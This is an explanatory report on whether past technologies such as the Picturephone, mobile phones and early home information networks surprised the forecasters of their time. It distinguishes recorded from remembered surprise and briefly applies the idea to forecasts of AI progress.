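# Was past technology surprising to forecasters of its time, or only in memory?

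## What does it mean to say that a technology was surprising?

Technological surprise is the mismatch between what people expected of a technology and what then happened. Historians, military planners and professional forecasters study it, and people also use it as evidence in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). One argument is that if the Wright brothers and the first nuclear physicists could not foresee their own breakthroughs, nobody should count on much warning of a breakthrough in AI. This argument depends on what people believed decades ago, which writers on the subject disagree about.

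Writers disagree about whether the internet was a surprise. Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, lists its spread among events that lay outside regular expectations and that people explained only afterwards. *Dispatches from Extremistan*, Brand's summary of one of Taleb's talks, adds the personal computer and Google. "As a society we missed it," the technology writer Kevin Kelly wrote of the internet in The Technium's *The Unpredicted vs the Over-Expected*. But a participant in *Futurism's Track Record*, an online discussion from about 2014, called this a misconception and pointed to "A Logic Named Joe", a 1946 story by Murray Leinster with networked home computers, voice control and something like a search engine. Another participant objected that pulp magazines printed so much varied science fiction that a reader could find a match for almost any later invention.

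These people are not quite contradicting each other, because the word "surprising" covers several questions. One is whether anyone had described a networked home computer by 1946. Another is whether many people in 1985 expected most households to go online.

### What was unexpected

The National Academies' 2009 symposium report, *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter*, noted that "technology surprise" had no standard definition. It gave a list from the US Defense Intelligence Agency: a scientific breakthrough, the revelation of another party's secret progress, progress that comes sooner than expected, and a new application of existing means. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026) still uses that list. The list suits an army worried about an adversary, but it leaves out much of what surprises civilians, such as how many people buy a device. A fuller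 list includes six things people can be wrong about: whether a device is possible, what form it will take, when it will arrive, how widely it will spread, what its owners will use it for, and what it will do to society.

The jet engine surprised experts because they had doubted it was possible. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged a gas turbine for aircraft quite impractical, because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower when piston engines weighed slightly over one. Within a year the British were running a turbine at 0.4 pounds per horsepower, according to the economist Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996). With radar the surprise was in the timing, since Britain and Germany both had it in 1940 but Britain's was further along.

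People misjudged both the form computers would take and how widely they would spread. The prevailing view before 1950 was that a few machines would satisfy world demand. Rosenberg partly defends that view because the market for machines like the ENIAC really was small. The ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, contained 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long. People failed to foresee that computers would become small, cheap and reliable. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* (Odlyzko, 2010) reports that cars, railways and wireless telephones also spread further than even some of their promoters expected.

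Rosenberg thinks the question "Will it work?" has had too much attention, and that the more interesting failures of foresight come after a device already works. Guglielmo Marconi built radio for ships, navies and newspapers that needed to send private messages from point to point, and did not think of broadcasting. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs at first refused to patent the laser because light had never mattered to the telephone business. They missed its importance partly because the laser was of little use to telephony without good optical fibre, so they would have had to foresee two inventions. Habit also contributes to such failures, as when people in the 1830s thought of railways as feeders for canals. Rosenberg calls his own evidence anecdotal, and he picked innovations that turned out to matter enormously, so his sample leaves out the many inventions that contemporaries rightly dismissed.

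Effects on society are even harder to predict. Supporters and opponents of the railway both expected it to make horses obsolete. Odlyzko points out that goods and passengers still had to get to the station, so the number of horses grew, and in Britain it did not peak until 1905.

The post that opened *Futurism's Track Record* suggests how these six kinds of error differ in practice. Its author had read many old predictions and had the impression, without counting, that futurists did fairly well on what would become feasible, were often too optimistic about dates, and showed little ability to predict social consequences or which products would sell. If this is roughly right, it explains much of the dispute. People who say that nobody saw a technology coming tend to mean its spread and uses, while people who answer with an old story or sketch are talking about the device.

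### Unexpected by whom

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes an inner circle of researchers, the scientists outside it, and the general public. By his account, even the inner circle predicts timing badly. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Most of the world learned that atomic weapons existed from the headlines about Hiroshima. He thinks this happens because the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else estimates it from what they know themselves. He concludes that human-level AI could be close even while most experts sincerely feel that it is decades away.

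Secrecy widens the gap between what a technology's builders expect and what the public expects. The builders of the Bombe, the machine that helped the British read German Enigma messages, had expected it to work. The public had no chance to anticipate it because the British kept it classified until the mid-1970s.

Investors and professional forecasters are two more groups. Western Union, the telegraph company, turned down Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent at $100,000, but this is weaker evidence of poor foresight than a written prediction would be, since a firm can believe in a technology and still dislike the price. People within one group can also disagree. Marconi saw no future in broadcasting, while David Sarnoff, who later led the radio company RCA, pictured music and news reaching every household. Whether radio surprised the industry therefore depends on which of them is taken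 to represent it.

### Imagining a device and forecasting it

In a 1964 talk, the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke said that "one day" surgeons in Edinburgh might operate on patients in New Zealand (reproduced in The Marginalian, 2011). He gave no date, so the prediction can never be proved wrong. Elsewhere in the talk, as quoted in Flashbak's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts The World In 2100*, he said that a man might run his business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London, "possibly 50 years from now". A reader in 2014 could check that prediction, but Clarke gave no probability, and "possibly" commits him to very little. In 2001 he described his aim as outlining possible futures, and said that nobody can see into the real one.

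Clarke also published a table in 1963 that sorted inventions into "expected" and "unexpected". Kelly, in The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, knows of no data behind it. By his reconstruction, Clarke asked himself whether a Leonardo da Vinci or a Benjamin Franklin would grasp the basic idea of the invention on seeing it. This tests how easily a clever person can picture a device, which has little to do with whether anyone expected it. Kelly's own verdicts changed with the test. Applying Clarke's, he treated the World Wide Web as the universal library that people had long sought. In his later essay, he looked for stories about linked documents and content that anyone could post, and judged the internet to be the great unpredicted technology.

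In this report, a contemporaneous forecast is a dated, written statement about a technology's future, made before anyone knew the outcome. To resolve a forecast is to decide whether it came true. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to learn from old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and found that many cannot be resolved. One, from 1964, was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is precise enough to resolve.

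Hardly any of these forecasters gave a probability. Muehlhauser found that they either left out their confidence or used words such as "likely", which different readers take to mean very different probabilities. They also had little reason to be exact, since most of the exercises he saw included no concrete plan to check the forecasts later.

Old forecasts and stories can be informative even when they give no probabilities. A precise forecast can be wrong by a measurable amount: the 1940 committee's weight estimate for the gas turbine was nearly 40 times too high. A vague forecast can be clearly right or wrong if every reasonable reading of it gives the same answer. Even a story that predicts nothing shows that its author had thought of the device. But a handful of such cases cannot show how well people foresaw technology in general. Muehlhauser observes that writers list a few prescient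 examples if they believe in long-range forecasting and a few embarrassing ones if they don't.

### Surprise on record and surprise in memory

Recorded surprise is the gap between an outcome and the forecasts made before it. Remembered surprise is how unexpected people say the outcome was, looking back. Winograd schemas, which test whether a computer can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, provide evidence of each kind. In *What has surprised me in computer technology*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis gives an example of remembered surprise: he recalls that he had been "loudly assuring everyone" that the test was safe until researchers turned to knowledge-based methods, and that a language model then proved him wrong. For recorded surprise, Yudkowsky's 2017 essay quotes a conference panellist who felt quite confident that no technique would reach 80 or 90 percent on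 the test within two years. Anybody can check that forecast against published scores without relying on the panellist's memory.

The two measures differ because people's memories of their own expectations change. Hindsight bias, reviewed by Roese and Vohs (2012) in *Hindsight Bias*, is the tendency to believe, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. In reversed hindsight bias, people remember an outcome as less expected than their earlier judgement shows. Taleb includes ordinary hindsight bias in his definition of a black swan, an extreme event that people explain after the fact and come to see as predictable. He then invites readers to count, from an armchair, the inventions of their lifetime and compare them with what people had expected. A reader who does this without looking anything up relies on the same memory that Taleb has just called unreliable, and so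 measures remembered surprise.

Four combinations are possible:

- Surprising on record and in memory: nuclear fission as a source of energy. Yudkowsky reports that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and people still tell the story of the bomb as a shock.
- Surprising on record, not in memory: radio broadcasting. Its inventor had other plans for it, yet the use now looks so obvious that Rosenberg expects his readers to find Marconi's blindness odd.
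- Not surprising on record, surprising in memory: Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Lehman, in *Sputnik Like Events*, describes a launch that humiliated a superpower, but adds that it was not totally unexpected and that its consequences were harder to anticipate.
- Surprising neither on record nor in memory: probably the car, if we mean only the machine. Clarke thought it very easy to imagine, since everyone could picture a carriage without a horse.

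The memory half of each placement is looser than the record half. None of these writers measured what people remember.

### Surprise in bits

Where a forecaster did give a probability, there is a standard way to put a number on the surprise. The surprisal of an event is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave it:

surprisal = −log₂(p)

If the logarithm is base 2, the unit of surprise is the bit. An event given a 50 percent probability carries 1 bit of surprise when it happens, the same as either result of a fair coin toss. An event given 5 percent carries about 4.3 bits, and one given 1 percent about 6.6. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. An event the forecaster called certain carries no surprise, and one called impossible carries an infinite amount, so forecasters have good reason to avoid assigning a probability of zero.

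The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, so the surprisal was about 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 for the specialists. Both figures measure surprise at the date, since a person could give a gold medal by 2025 a very low probability and still think one by 2040 nearly certain.

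A high surprisal does not by itself show that the forecaster made a mistake. Suppose a forecaster gives each of twenty unrelated inventions a 5 percent chance of arriving, and exactly one arrives. That arrival has a surprisal of 4.3 bits. Each of the other nineteen had a 95 percent chance of not arriving and adds about 0.07 bits, which brings the total for all twenty to 5.7 bits. A forecaster who gave every invention a 50 percent chance would have totaled 20 bits. The first forecaster did well, but a historian who writes only about the invention that arrived will report that it surprised an expert.

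### Cases, rates and jumps

People who argue from history about a new technology usually rely on a reference class, a set of past cases they treat as similar to the new one. The share of those cases in which something happened is the base rate, which serves as a first estimate for the new case. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* describes how the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, included base rates in the short training it gave participants. If 5 of 50 past technologies arrived in a sudden leap, the base rate is 10 percent. If the person compiling the list remembered all 5 leaps but forgot 30 of the other technologies, they would calculate a base rate of 25 percent.

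A discontinuity is a jump on some measure of progress far above what the earlier trend implied. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, measures its size in years of progress at the old rate. If a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year and one invention adds 60, that is a discontinuity of about 30 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collected historical examples to judge whether AI is likely to jump in the same way. Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity doesn't depend on what anyone expected. If a government announces a record-breaking telescope ten years before it opens, the jump can be large without surprising anyone. A trend can also surprise people just by continuing, if they expected it to stall.

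## Were video calling and the smartphone foreseen?

People forecast video calling and mobile phones separately, overestimating demand for the first and underestimating demand for the second. Writers and cartoonists described video calls from the 1870s onwards. In the 1960s AT&T, which ran most of America's telephones, expected a million video telephones to be in use by 1980, but hardly anyone took one. The best-known forecast for mobile phones was far too low.

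### Video calls in cartoons and stories

In December 1878, two years after Alexander Graham Bell invented the telephone, the British humour magazine *Punch* printed a drawing by George du Maurier called *Edison's Telephonoscope*. The caption describes a London couple who set up an "electric camera-obscura" over their bedroom mantelpiece every evening and talk "through the wire" with their children on the other side of the world. The father asks his daughter in Ceylon to come closer so he can whisper, then asks the name of a charming young lady in the game he is watching.

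Du Maurier got the use right, since families separated by an ocean do now call each other this way, but he was joking about Thomas Edison. Roberts, who studied the background to the drawing, describes a "discovery mania" in which the press greeted Edison's inventions with both zeal and scepticism. There was a real telephonoscope, a sort of megaphone for the ear, and readers would have known about it. The drawing shows that somebody could picture a video call in 1878, but not that anybody expected one.

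The stories that followed have the same limitation. Gizmodo quotes Mark Twain's 1898 story *From the London Times in 1904*, in which a condemned man passes the time with a "telectroscope", calling up one part of the world after another and talking with the people there. Twain set the story only six years ahead, but the date is part of the plot rather than a forecast. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live in underground rooms, see and hear their friends through a machine, and are wary of touching one another. Forster was more interested in how such a machine would affect people than in when it might arrive.

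Hugo Gernsback, a magazine editor and science fiction writer, included a videophone called the "Telephot" in a novel set in 2660, which he began to serialise in 1911. In *The Picturephone in Your Future*, Gernsback (1964) wrote that this was probably the first appearance of the idea in words and pictures. Although he had followed the subject all his life, he did not know that *Punch* had published the idea more than thirty years before his novel.

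Isaac Asimov's 1964 article about the world of 2014 comes closer to a forecast, because it has a date. He wrote that people would see as well as hear the person they telephoned, and would also use the screen to study documents and photographs and read passages from books. Gizmodo, which quotes the article, argues that his admirers give him too much credit, because dozens of people had predicted video telephones in the 1950s and 1960s and Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, was already building them. That seems fair about the device. Gizmodo also suggests that Asimov's forecast fell short because it left out the internet. That is a harsher test, since he was describing what a caller would see, not how the picture would get there. He did not say how many people would make such calls.

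### The Picturephone

AT&T, whose Bell System supplied most American telephone service as a regulated monopoly, unveiled the Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in April 1964. In June it opened public booths in New York, Washington and Chicago, where a three-minute call cost between $16 and $27. Gernsback called the device "an assured fixture" that September. He expected the price to fall close to that of an ordinary long-distance call, and he thought people would use the Picturephone to buy ties, dresses and rugs once it had colour. Some newspaper columnists had objected that it would invade women's privacy, but Gernsback dismissed the objection because callers had to press a button to become visible.

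The clearest forecast from inside the company is in *The Picture of the Future*, the May/June 1969 issue of Bell Labs' magazine. Julius Molnar, the laboratory's executive vice president, predicted that "before the turn of the century" the Picturephone would displace existing means of communication, much as the telephone had displaced letters and telegrams. He also expected it to make many trips unnecessary and reduce the need for dense cities, and he hoped that traffic in those cities would stop growing.

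Molnar's colleagues described how the new desktop model worked. One pair of wires carried the voice and two more pairs carried the pictures, one in each direction, with a device about every mile to correct the signal. For distances over six miles, the system turned voice and picture into a digital stream. The black-and-white screen measured 5.5 by 5 inches. The engineers were already working on colour, on conference calls that would show the speaker on everyone else's screen, and on saving capacity by sending only the parts of the picture that had changed. Video calls today use all three, so the engineers judged well where the technology was going.

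They had less evidence about customers. They expected large corporations to take up the service first and homes to follow gradually. A trial with 41 sets in Westinghouse's offices had just begun, and the magazine reported that users were enthusiastic. Molnar made his prediction even though he had noticed that newcomers worried about how they would look on the screen, which he took as a sign of "how difficult it is to predict the way people will respond".

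AT&T forecast a million Picturephone sets for 1980. It said that "perhaps one million sets" could make the service a billion-dollar business by then, in a statement quoted in NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II*. Three later accounts also give a million for 1980 but differ on other dates. For 1975, Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* gives 100,000 subscribers, while Digital Trends gives 50,000 sets in 25 cities. *When Media Are New*, a book about how people adopt new media, gives two million sets by 1985, while *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* gives three million by the mid-1980s. AT&T may have issued several forecasts.

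Commercial service began in Pittsburgh in mid-1970, at $160 a month. A year later the city had 33 Picturephones, according to Invention & Technology. NYU Poly Archives puts the peak in Chicago at 453, in early 1973. But Smith (2021), in *Why Do Good Ideas Fail?*, counts 46 subscribers in Chicago two years after the launch, and Gizmodo's *A Brief History of the Videophone That Almost Was* gives 100 for the whole country by 1973. Some of these figures may be for sets and others for subscribers, since one company could put sets on many desks. Even the highest figures for the two cities add up to fewer than 500, about a hundredth of the lower forecast for 1975. AT&T gave up trying to sell the Picturephone nationwide in 1973.

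How surprised should AT&T have been? It published no probability, so nobody can convert the miss into bits, and a single number can hide very different beliefs. *When Media Are New* splits the expected demand for a new product into two parts:

D(m) = Σ p(n) × d(m | n), summed over n from 1 to m

Here p(n) is the probability that the product takes off in period n, and d(m | n) is the demand in period m if it does. A planner who was certain of a million sets would forecast a million, and so would a planner who saw equal chances of two million sets and practically none. When the product failed, the first planner's surprise would have been infinite and the second's would have been 1 bit.

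According to the book, no known published forecast had predicted the failure of a new medium, although most new communication products fail. If forecasters habitually leave out the possibility of failure, their numbers are estimates of demand that assume people want the product. Molnar's article seems to make this assumption, since it discusses the cost of the service and the engineering still to do, but not the possibility that customers would prefer an ordinary telephone.

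### Why people did not want it, or did not want it yet

A. Michael Noll worked at Bell Labs in the 1960s and later did market research at AT&T. His *Anatomy of a failure* (1992) called the Picturephone an impressive technical success that failed in the market. He thought neither technology nor cost had much to do with the failure. NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* quotes his explanation from that year that people did not want a Picturephone in their homes or offices because seeing the other person added little to a call and spoiled its intimacy. They also had to think about their appearance and stay in front of the camera. When Noll polled his lecture audiences, some people said they would like to see the person at the other end, very few said they would like to be seen, and a number of them said they would pay extra to be without video.

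It is less clear whether AT&T could have known this before the launch. In 1992 Noll wrote that the company's market research had shown that people did not want the Picturephone, and that large companies distort such research once top management has committed to a product. In *Memories* (2015), he contradicts this account, writing that the only consumer research was the demonstration at the World's Fair and that the problem was a belief that "Bell Labs knew best". Smith, a historian, supports the earlier account, writing that AT&T commissioned numerous studies and trials, and that managers paid attention to the positive results and discounted considerable evidence of misgivings. If Smith is right, the failure should have surprised the people who ran those studies much less than it surprised Molnar.

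Other explanations make it more plausible that a second attempt would succeed. *Our love affair with the videophone* summarises a 2004 paper in which Steve Schnaars and Cliff Wymbs agreed that the Picturephone met no consumer need, but also blamed its cost, a depressed economy and the lack of a critical mass of users. Smith describes the last problem as circular, because a video telephone is of little use until other people have one, so few people buy one and it remains of little use.

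The historian Kenneth Lipartito questions whether "failure" is the right word for the Picturephone. *The Genesis of the Picturephone* (NYU Poly Archives), which draws mainly on Lipartito's *Picturephone and the information age* (2003), explains why AT&T went ahead. Nearly everyone already had a telephone, so the company wanted a new business, and talk of a coming information revolution was popular. Lipartito also wrote that after a bold project fails "others continue along the same road" (quoted in NYU Poly Archives' *Illusion of Failure*). This is true of video calling, but it would be a poor defence of the forecast, because AT&T had predicted sales of its own service by a certain year.

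These explanations lead to different forecasts. If people dislike being seen, a cheaper videophone will fail too. If the videophone failed mainly because it was expensive and there was nobody to call, video calling should spread once enough people own a camera and a screen for other reasons.

### The second attempt and the eventual success

AT&T tried again in 1992 with the VideoPhone 2500, a colour model that cost $1,499 and showed at most ten frames a second. Noll asked why it should succeed when the Picturephone had not, and it flopped.

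That April five graduate students at Washington University completed *The Videophone* (Ackerman, Chen and colleagues, 1992), an assessment of the technology that included evidence on whether people wanted to be seen. In tests by AT&T, users had let a videophone ring 11 times on average before answering, while they fixed their hair and clothes and tidied their desks. But when the students questioned 139 people in public places such as supermarkets and shopping centres, 43 percent said they would be likely to use a videophone if cost were no object. Noll's audiences had been more reluctant, though he asked a different question and did not publish counts.

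The students also asked computer and telecommunications specialists what share of American businesses and households would own a videophone by 2002, and fifteen answered. For businesses, the mean was 25 percent and the median 20. For households, the median was only 1 percent, but a few optimists pulled the mean up to 6. The lowest household answer was zero, and the highest was a range that reached 70 percent. This is a tiny group of volunteers from electronic mailing lists, and several had done no research on videophones. Still, their answers are numerical forecasts made at the time, and they show that by 1992 confidence like Molnar's was rare.

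Their comments are more impressive than their percentages. A member of AT&T's own technical staff wrote that "the videophone is a dead end" and forecast zero for both businesses and homes. Others thought video calling would arrive in another form. One expected videophones to enter the home as attachments to computers, and another dismissed AT&T's model as a loser and recommended video on the desktop PC. An editor at a data communications magazine expected "a ubiquitous videophone/computer/TV in every house" by about 2012. A doctoral student in Germany wrote, "Maybe videophones become mobile." When Ackerman and colleagues asked which technologies would do better than the videophone, six of the fifteen named networked computers or a device combining computer, telephone and television.

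The household forecasts are hard to judge because the questionnaire did not specify whether a computer with a camera counts as a videophone. If it doesn't, the respondents who said zero or 1 percent were about right and have remained so. If it does, the answer for 2002 depends on how many families had bought a camera by then and whether owning one is enough to count.

The argument went on for at least another decade. In 1995 *Prospects for video telephony* replied that Noll had overstated his case. It argued that costs, standards and data networks were all improving, that recent trials had found people who kept using video, and that home users would mostly make routine social calls. *Invention & Technology* agreed with Noll some time after 2000, when calls over the internet were already possible. It called the Picturephone the technology of the future that "always has been, always will be",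 because most people do not want to see or be seen on the telephone. It said the columnists Gernsback had mocked in 1964 "were right after all".

Those who doubted that the public would use video calling turned out to be wrong, at least about most people. Pew Research Center's *Video Calling and Video Chat* (2010) reported that 19 percent of American adults had tried a video call by that summer. In 2021 Pew found that 81 percent had talked with others by video since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The real increase was probably somewhat larger, because the first figure includes anyone who had ever tried a video call and the second covers only a year or so. The two surveys cannot show how much of the increase came before lockdowns gave people a strong reason to try it.

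The popular reading that everybody foresaw video calling, and that the only surprise was how late it came, fits only some forecasters. It fits Molnar, who expected video calling to replace the telephone by 2000. Asimov's date of 2014 was reasonable, so the timing would not have surprised him. Noll would have been surprised that it caught on at all, as would a reader who trusted Invention & Technology. By the 1990s many informed people had watched video calling fail twice and had lowered their expectations. Its success might have startled someone who knew the literature of 1992, though it would have seemed overdue to anyone who had read only the forecasts of the 1960s.

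AT&T expected people to rent a separate appliance from the telephone company, which never happened, so the reading is also wrong to treat its forecast as correct but premature. People instead got video calling through services such as Skype and Apple's iChat, on computers and phones that increasingly had built-in cameras. *When Media Are New* uses the term "Trojan Horse strategy" for putting a new service on equipment people already own, so that they can try it at little cost or risk. This strategy avoids the circular problem Smith describes, because callers no longer have to persuade relatives to buy a special machine. Its success also counts against the view that people simply hated being seen. Many may have disliked it, but not enough to refuse video calls once they cost almost nothing.

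### The telephone in a pocket

The idea of a portable telephone is also old. Nikola Tesla described a pocket-sized instrument in a 1909 interview, and the cartoonist W. K. Haselden drew pocket telephones long before anyone could buy one. According to Invention & Technology, by 1960 the American magazine *Changing Times* was predicting hand-held portable phones, fax machines and worldwide direct dialling. The same article predicted the video telephone. A reader in 1960 had no obvious way to tell that the video telephone would be a failure ten years later and that portable phones would eventually sell in the billions.

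Forecasts of how widely mobile phones would spread were much worse. In the 1980s the consulting firm McKinsey reportedly told AT&T that the total market for mobile phones would be 900,000 subscribers by 2000. The United States had roughly 100 million by then, so the forecast was too low by a factor of more than a hundred. According to *When Media Are New*, AT&T left the business because of this forecast and an analysis of its own, then returned about a decade later by acquiring McCaw Communications, at an overall cost of $16 billion. The book calls the forecast "reported", which makes it weaker evidence than Molnar's prediction, which anyone can read in the magazine where he made it. AT&T's expensive return at least shows that the company came to regret leaving.

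The number may have been low because planners misjudged who would use the phones, as Marconi had with radio. According to *When Media Are New*, people at first saw the mobile phone mainly as a tool for emergency workers. A market of under a million looks sensible if planners counted only ambulance crews, police officers and some travelling executives. In the first decade, it became clear that millions of other people also wanted to make calls away from a fixed line, though few had been asking for it.

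Forecasters also overestimated some mobile technology. In 1998 Wall Street analysts expected 30 million people to be using satellite telephones by 2006. The company that launched the service in 1998 went bankrupt in 1999, and by 2006 there were about half a million users, many of them in remote places such as oil rigs. Investors were right that people would want to telephone from anywhere, but they bet on the wrong technology and did not see ordinary cellular networks as a threat. AT&T had made a similar mistake with the Picturephone.

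### The telephone as a computer

A smartphone is also a computer, and forecasts that telephones and computers would merge have a separate history. Users of the 1969 Picturephone could already query a distant computer with the push buttons and see the answer on the screen. In 1992 the AT&T engineer who called the videophone a dead end listed "smart" telephones with computer screens, along with mobile phones and computer bulletin boards, among the technologies that would let people do business in new ways. In 1995 Bill Gates, the head of Microsoft, described a pocket computer he called the "wallet PC". The same year the astronomer Clifford Stoll, in his book *Silicon Snake Oil*, denied that his telephone would ever merge with his computer. So by the mid-1990s well-informed people had considered the combination, and they disagreed about whether it would happen.

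Also in 1995, a telecommunications consulting group forecast that 50 to 60 percent of American households would have an enhanced "screen phone" by 2005, a telephone that would give access to online information without a PC. *When Media Are New* records that the actual share was zero. As worded, the forecast failed completely, and a company that had built a factory for screen phones would have lost its money. The consultants could be credited with foreseeing that people would go online by telephone, even though they were wrong about the kind of telephone, but by that standard AT&T's forecast of a million Picturephones would also count as a success.

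Forecasters probably found it hardest to foresee what people would do with the device. *When Media Are New* treats the mobile phone as a platform, meaning it carries many different services. To forecast demand for a platform, a planner has to add up the demand for all the services it will support, including those nobody has invented. The book notes that when telephone companies were replacing rotary dials with push buttons, forecasters failed to predict the success of a variety of services that the buttons made possible. A smartphone supports far more services, so forecasters could miss many more. Even around 2010, the book left open whether people would carry more and more separate devices or whether new services would go into existing ones, as was already happening with mobile phones.

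In *Telecommunications Technology in the 1980s*, written in about 1977, Baer said that any attempt to predict the technology of 1990 was "doomed to failure", and suggested looking back to 1964 to see why. He limited himself to advances he thought people could anticipate during the 1980s, including some in mobile communications. His caution protected him from an error like Molnar's, but it would not have helped a company decide whether to stay in the mobile phone business.

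It also wasn't obvious at first that people would commonly make video calls on their phones. Pew Research Center found that in the summer of 2010, 23 percent of American internet users had taken part in a video call, while 7 percent of mobile phone owners had done so on their phones.

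## Was the internet foreseen?

People were describing home information networks decades before the World Wide Web, and by 1970 experts were estimating how large the market would be. They foresaw much of what households now do online, such as banking, shopping, watching films and working from home. They were worse at predicting which network would carry these services and who would supply the content. Many also expected these networks to benefit politics more than they have.

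### Two claims that nobody saw it coming

Kevin Kelly, the first executive editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, counts a forecast of the internet only if it described linked documents that anyone could post. In The Technium, he grants that science fiction had online encyclopedias and "world brains on a screen", but he does not count these. The closest forecast he knows of is a 1945 "technical memo" by the engineer Vannevar Bush, which he says few people read. He contrasts the internet with AI, which he thinks people over-expected.

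According to Silicon Valley Watcher's *Black Swans and Silicon Valley or the Unimaginable Impact of the Network*, Nassim Taleb names the internet, the personal computer and the laser as inventions whose impact nobody could have predicted. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, his prologue to *The Black Swan*, he writes that nothing in the past can convincingly point to the possibility of a Black Swan, and that almost no important technology came from design and planning.

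Taleb weakens the claim considerably in a footnote to the prologue, where he says that a black swan depends on the observer, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 were one for the victims but not for the attackers. By that standard, the internet could be a black swan to a newspaper owner but not to the engineers who built it. The claim then means only that some people failed to predict the internet, which is true of every technology. The stronger claim, that nothing pointed to the internet, is the one worth checking against the record.

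### From Bush to Licklider

Bush's "memo" was an article, "As We May Think", which appeared in *The Atlantic* in July 1945. *Life* printed a shortened version that September, so it had a much larger readership than Kelly implies. Bush imagined a desk called the memex that held a person's books and papers on microfilm. Its owner could link any two items, build long trails of linked pages, and copy a trail for a friend's memex. In his earlier essay, *We Are the Web* (2005), Kelly credits Bush with the core idea of the Web and says the first person to try to build it was Ted Nelson, who had little success with his own 1965 scheme. But no network connected one memex to another.

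Murray Leinster's 1946 story described a global network, though without hyperlinks. *Asking the wrong questions*, an essay by his grandson, recounts how the network in the story starts telling people things it thinks they ought to know. The grandson adds that Leinster, who had imagined such a network, could not imagine in the 1950s why his own daughter wanted to work.

Neither man said when any of this would happen. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who later ran computing research at ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave a timeline. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), he thought it reasonable to expect, in 10 or 15 years, a "thinking center" that combined a library with a computer, and a network of such centres joined by high-capacity lines. In 1968 he and Robert Taylor wrote that people online would form communities around shared interests instead of location. They also worried about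 whether being online would be a privilege or a right.

ARPA's network, the ARPANET, linked its first four sites in 1969, so Licklider's date was about right. He had an advantage over most forecasters because his agency was paying for the research. The ARPANET counts against Taleb's view that notable technologies do not come from planning, although nobody at ARPA planned online shops or social networks.

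### Thirty services for the home

The most detailed early forecast came from Paul Baran, one of the inventors of packet switching, the ARPANET's method of sending data in small blocks. In 1970 he and Andrew Lipinski surveyed experts for the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation that Baran had helped to found. They used the Delphi method. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see the combined results, and answer again, sometimes for several rounds, until they roughly agree.

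Roger W. Hough and Associates' *Pilot Study to Develop a Methodology to Forecast Canadian Demand* (1979) reprints the thirty services that Baran and Lipinski asked about. A household would be able to:

- pay bills and move money without cash
- order groceries from an up-to-date price list
- compare fares and book tickets
- choose any play or film from a video library
- see a restaurant's menu and reserve a table
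- read a newspaper made up to suit the reader's own preferences
- take courses, consult legal precedents and borrow library books
- do paid office work from home.

Baran's own summary, *Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home* (1975), forecast that the industry would essentially start in 1980 and grow to $20 billion a year.

When Boing Boing's *Prophecies of the Internet, 1971* (2011) published the list, one reader scored it "30 of 30", with a slight doubt about the remote secretary who types dictated letters. The list was nearly all correct about what people would eventually do, but much less accurate about when. By 1975 Baran was already writing an article to explain why nothing had happened. Even in December 1990, according to *The Market for New Residential Services*, only about a million American households subscribed to a commercial service of this general kind. Each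 would have had to spend $20,000 a year to reach the total annual spending Baran had forecast.

Lists like this one are also easier to get right than they look. In 1970, one of the Canadian study's authors had helped to draw up a list of some 400 possible communication services. Roger W. Hough and Associates quote its warning that readers should treat it as a list of possibilities, "with the probability of establishment left undefined". Nine years later, businesses were using a great many of the listed services, but almost the only home services that existed were burglar and fire alarms and a little banking by telephone.

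Another Boing Boing reader noticed that Baran's list left out user-made content, and thought the household in it was always a passive consumer. That is slightly overstated, since the list includes letters between homes and a good deal of remote work. But none of the thirty services lets a household publish anything to strangers.

It is not entirely clear who paid for the work. The Canadian study reports that AT&T paid about $250,000, while *Forecasting the Internet*, IFTF's later tribute to Baran, says the project grew out of an ARPA grant. IFTF's publications list includes several reports by Baran for different sponsors, including one on the telephone industry for AT&T, so each account may be true of a different report. If AT&T did pay for the home survey, the company heard from its experts about online shopping in the same year it began renting out the Picturephone.

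### The right uses on the wrong network

In 1982 the institute made another forecast, this time for the National Science Foundation, in a report called *Teletext and Videotex in the United States*. Teletext sent pages of text one way, to a television set. Videotex worked in both directions, over a telephone line or cable, so a customer could order goods or send a message. Reinhold (1982), in *Technology Could Transform Society*, reported the estimate that 40 percent of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century. A week later Walton (1982), in *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned*, reported that close to 40 percent could be using teletext by the early 1990s. The services and dates differ, so the institute may have made both forecasts.

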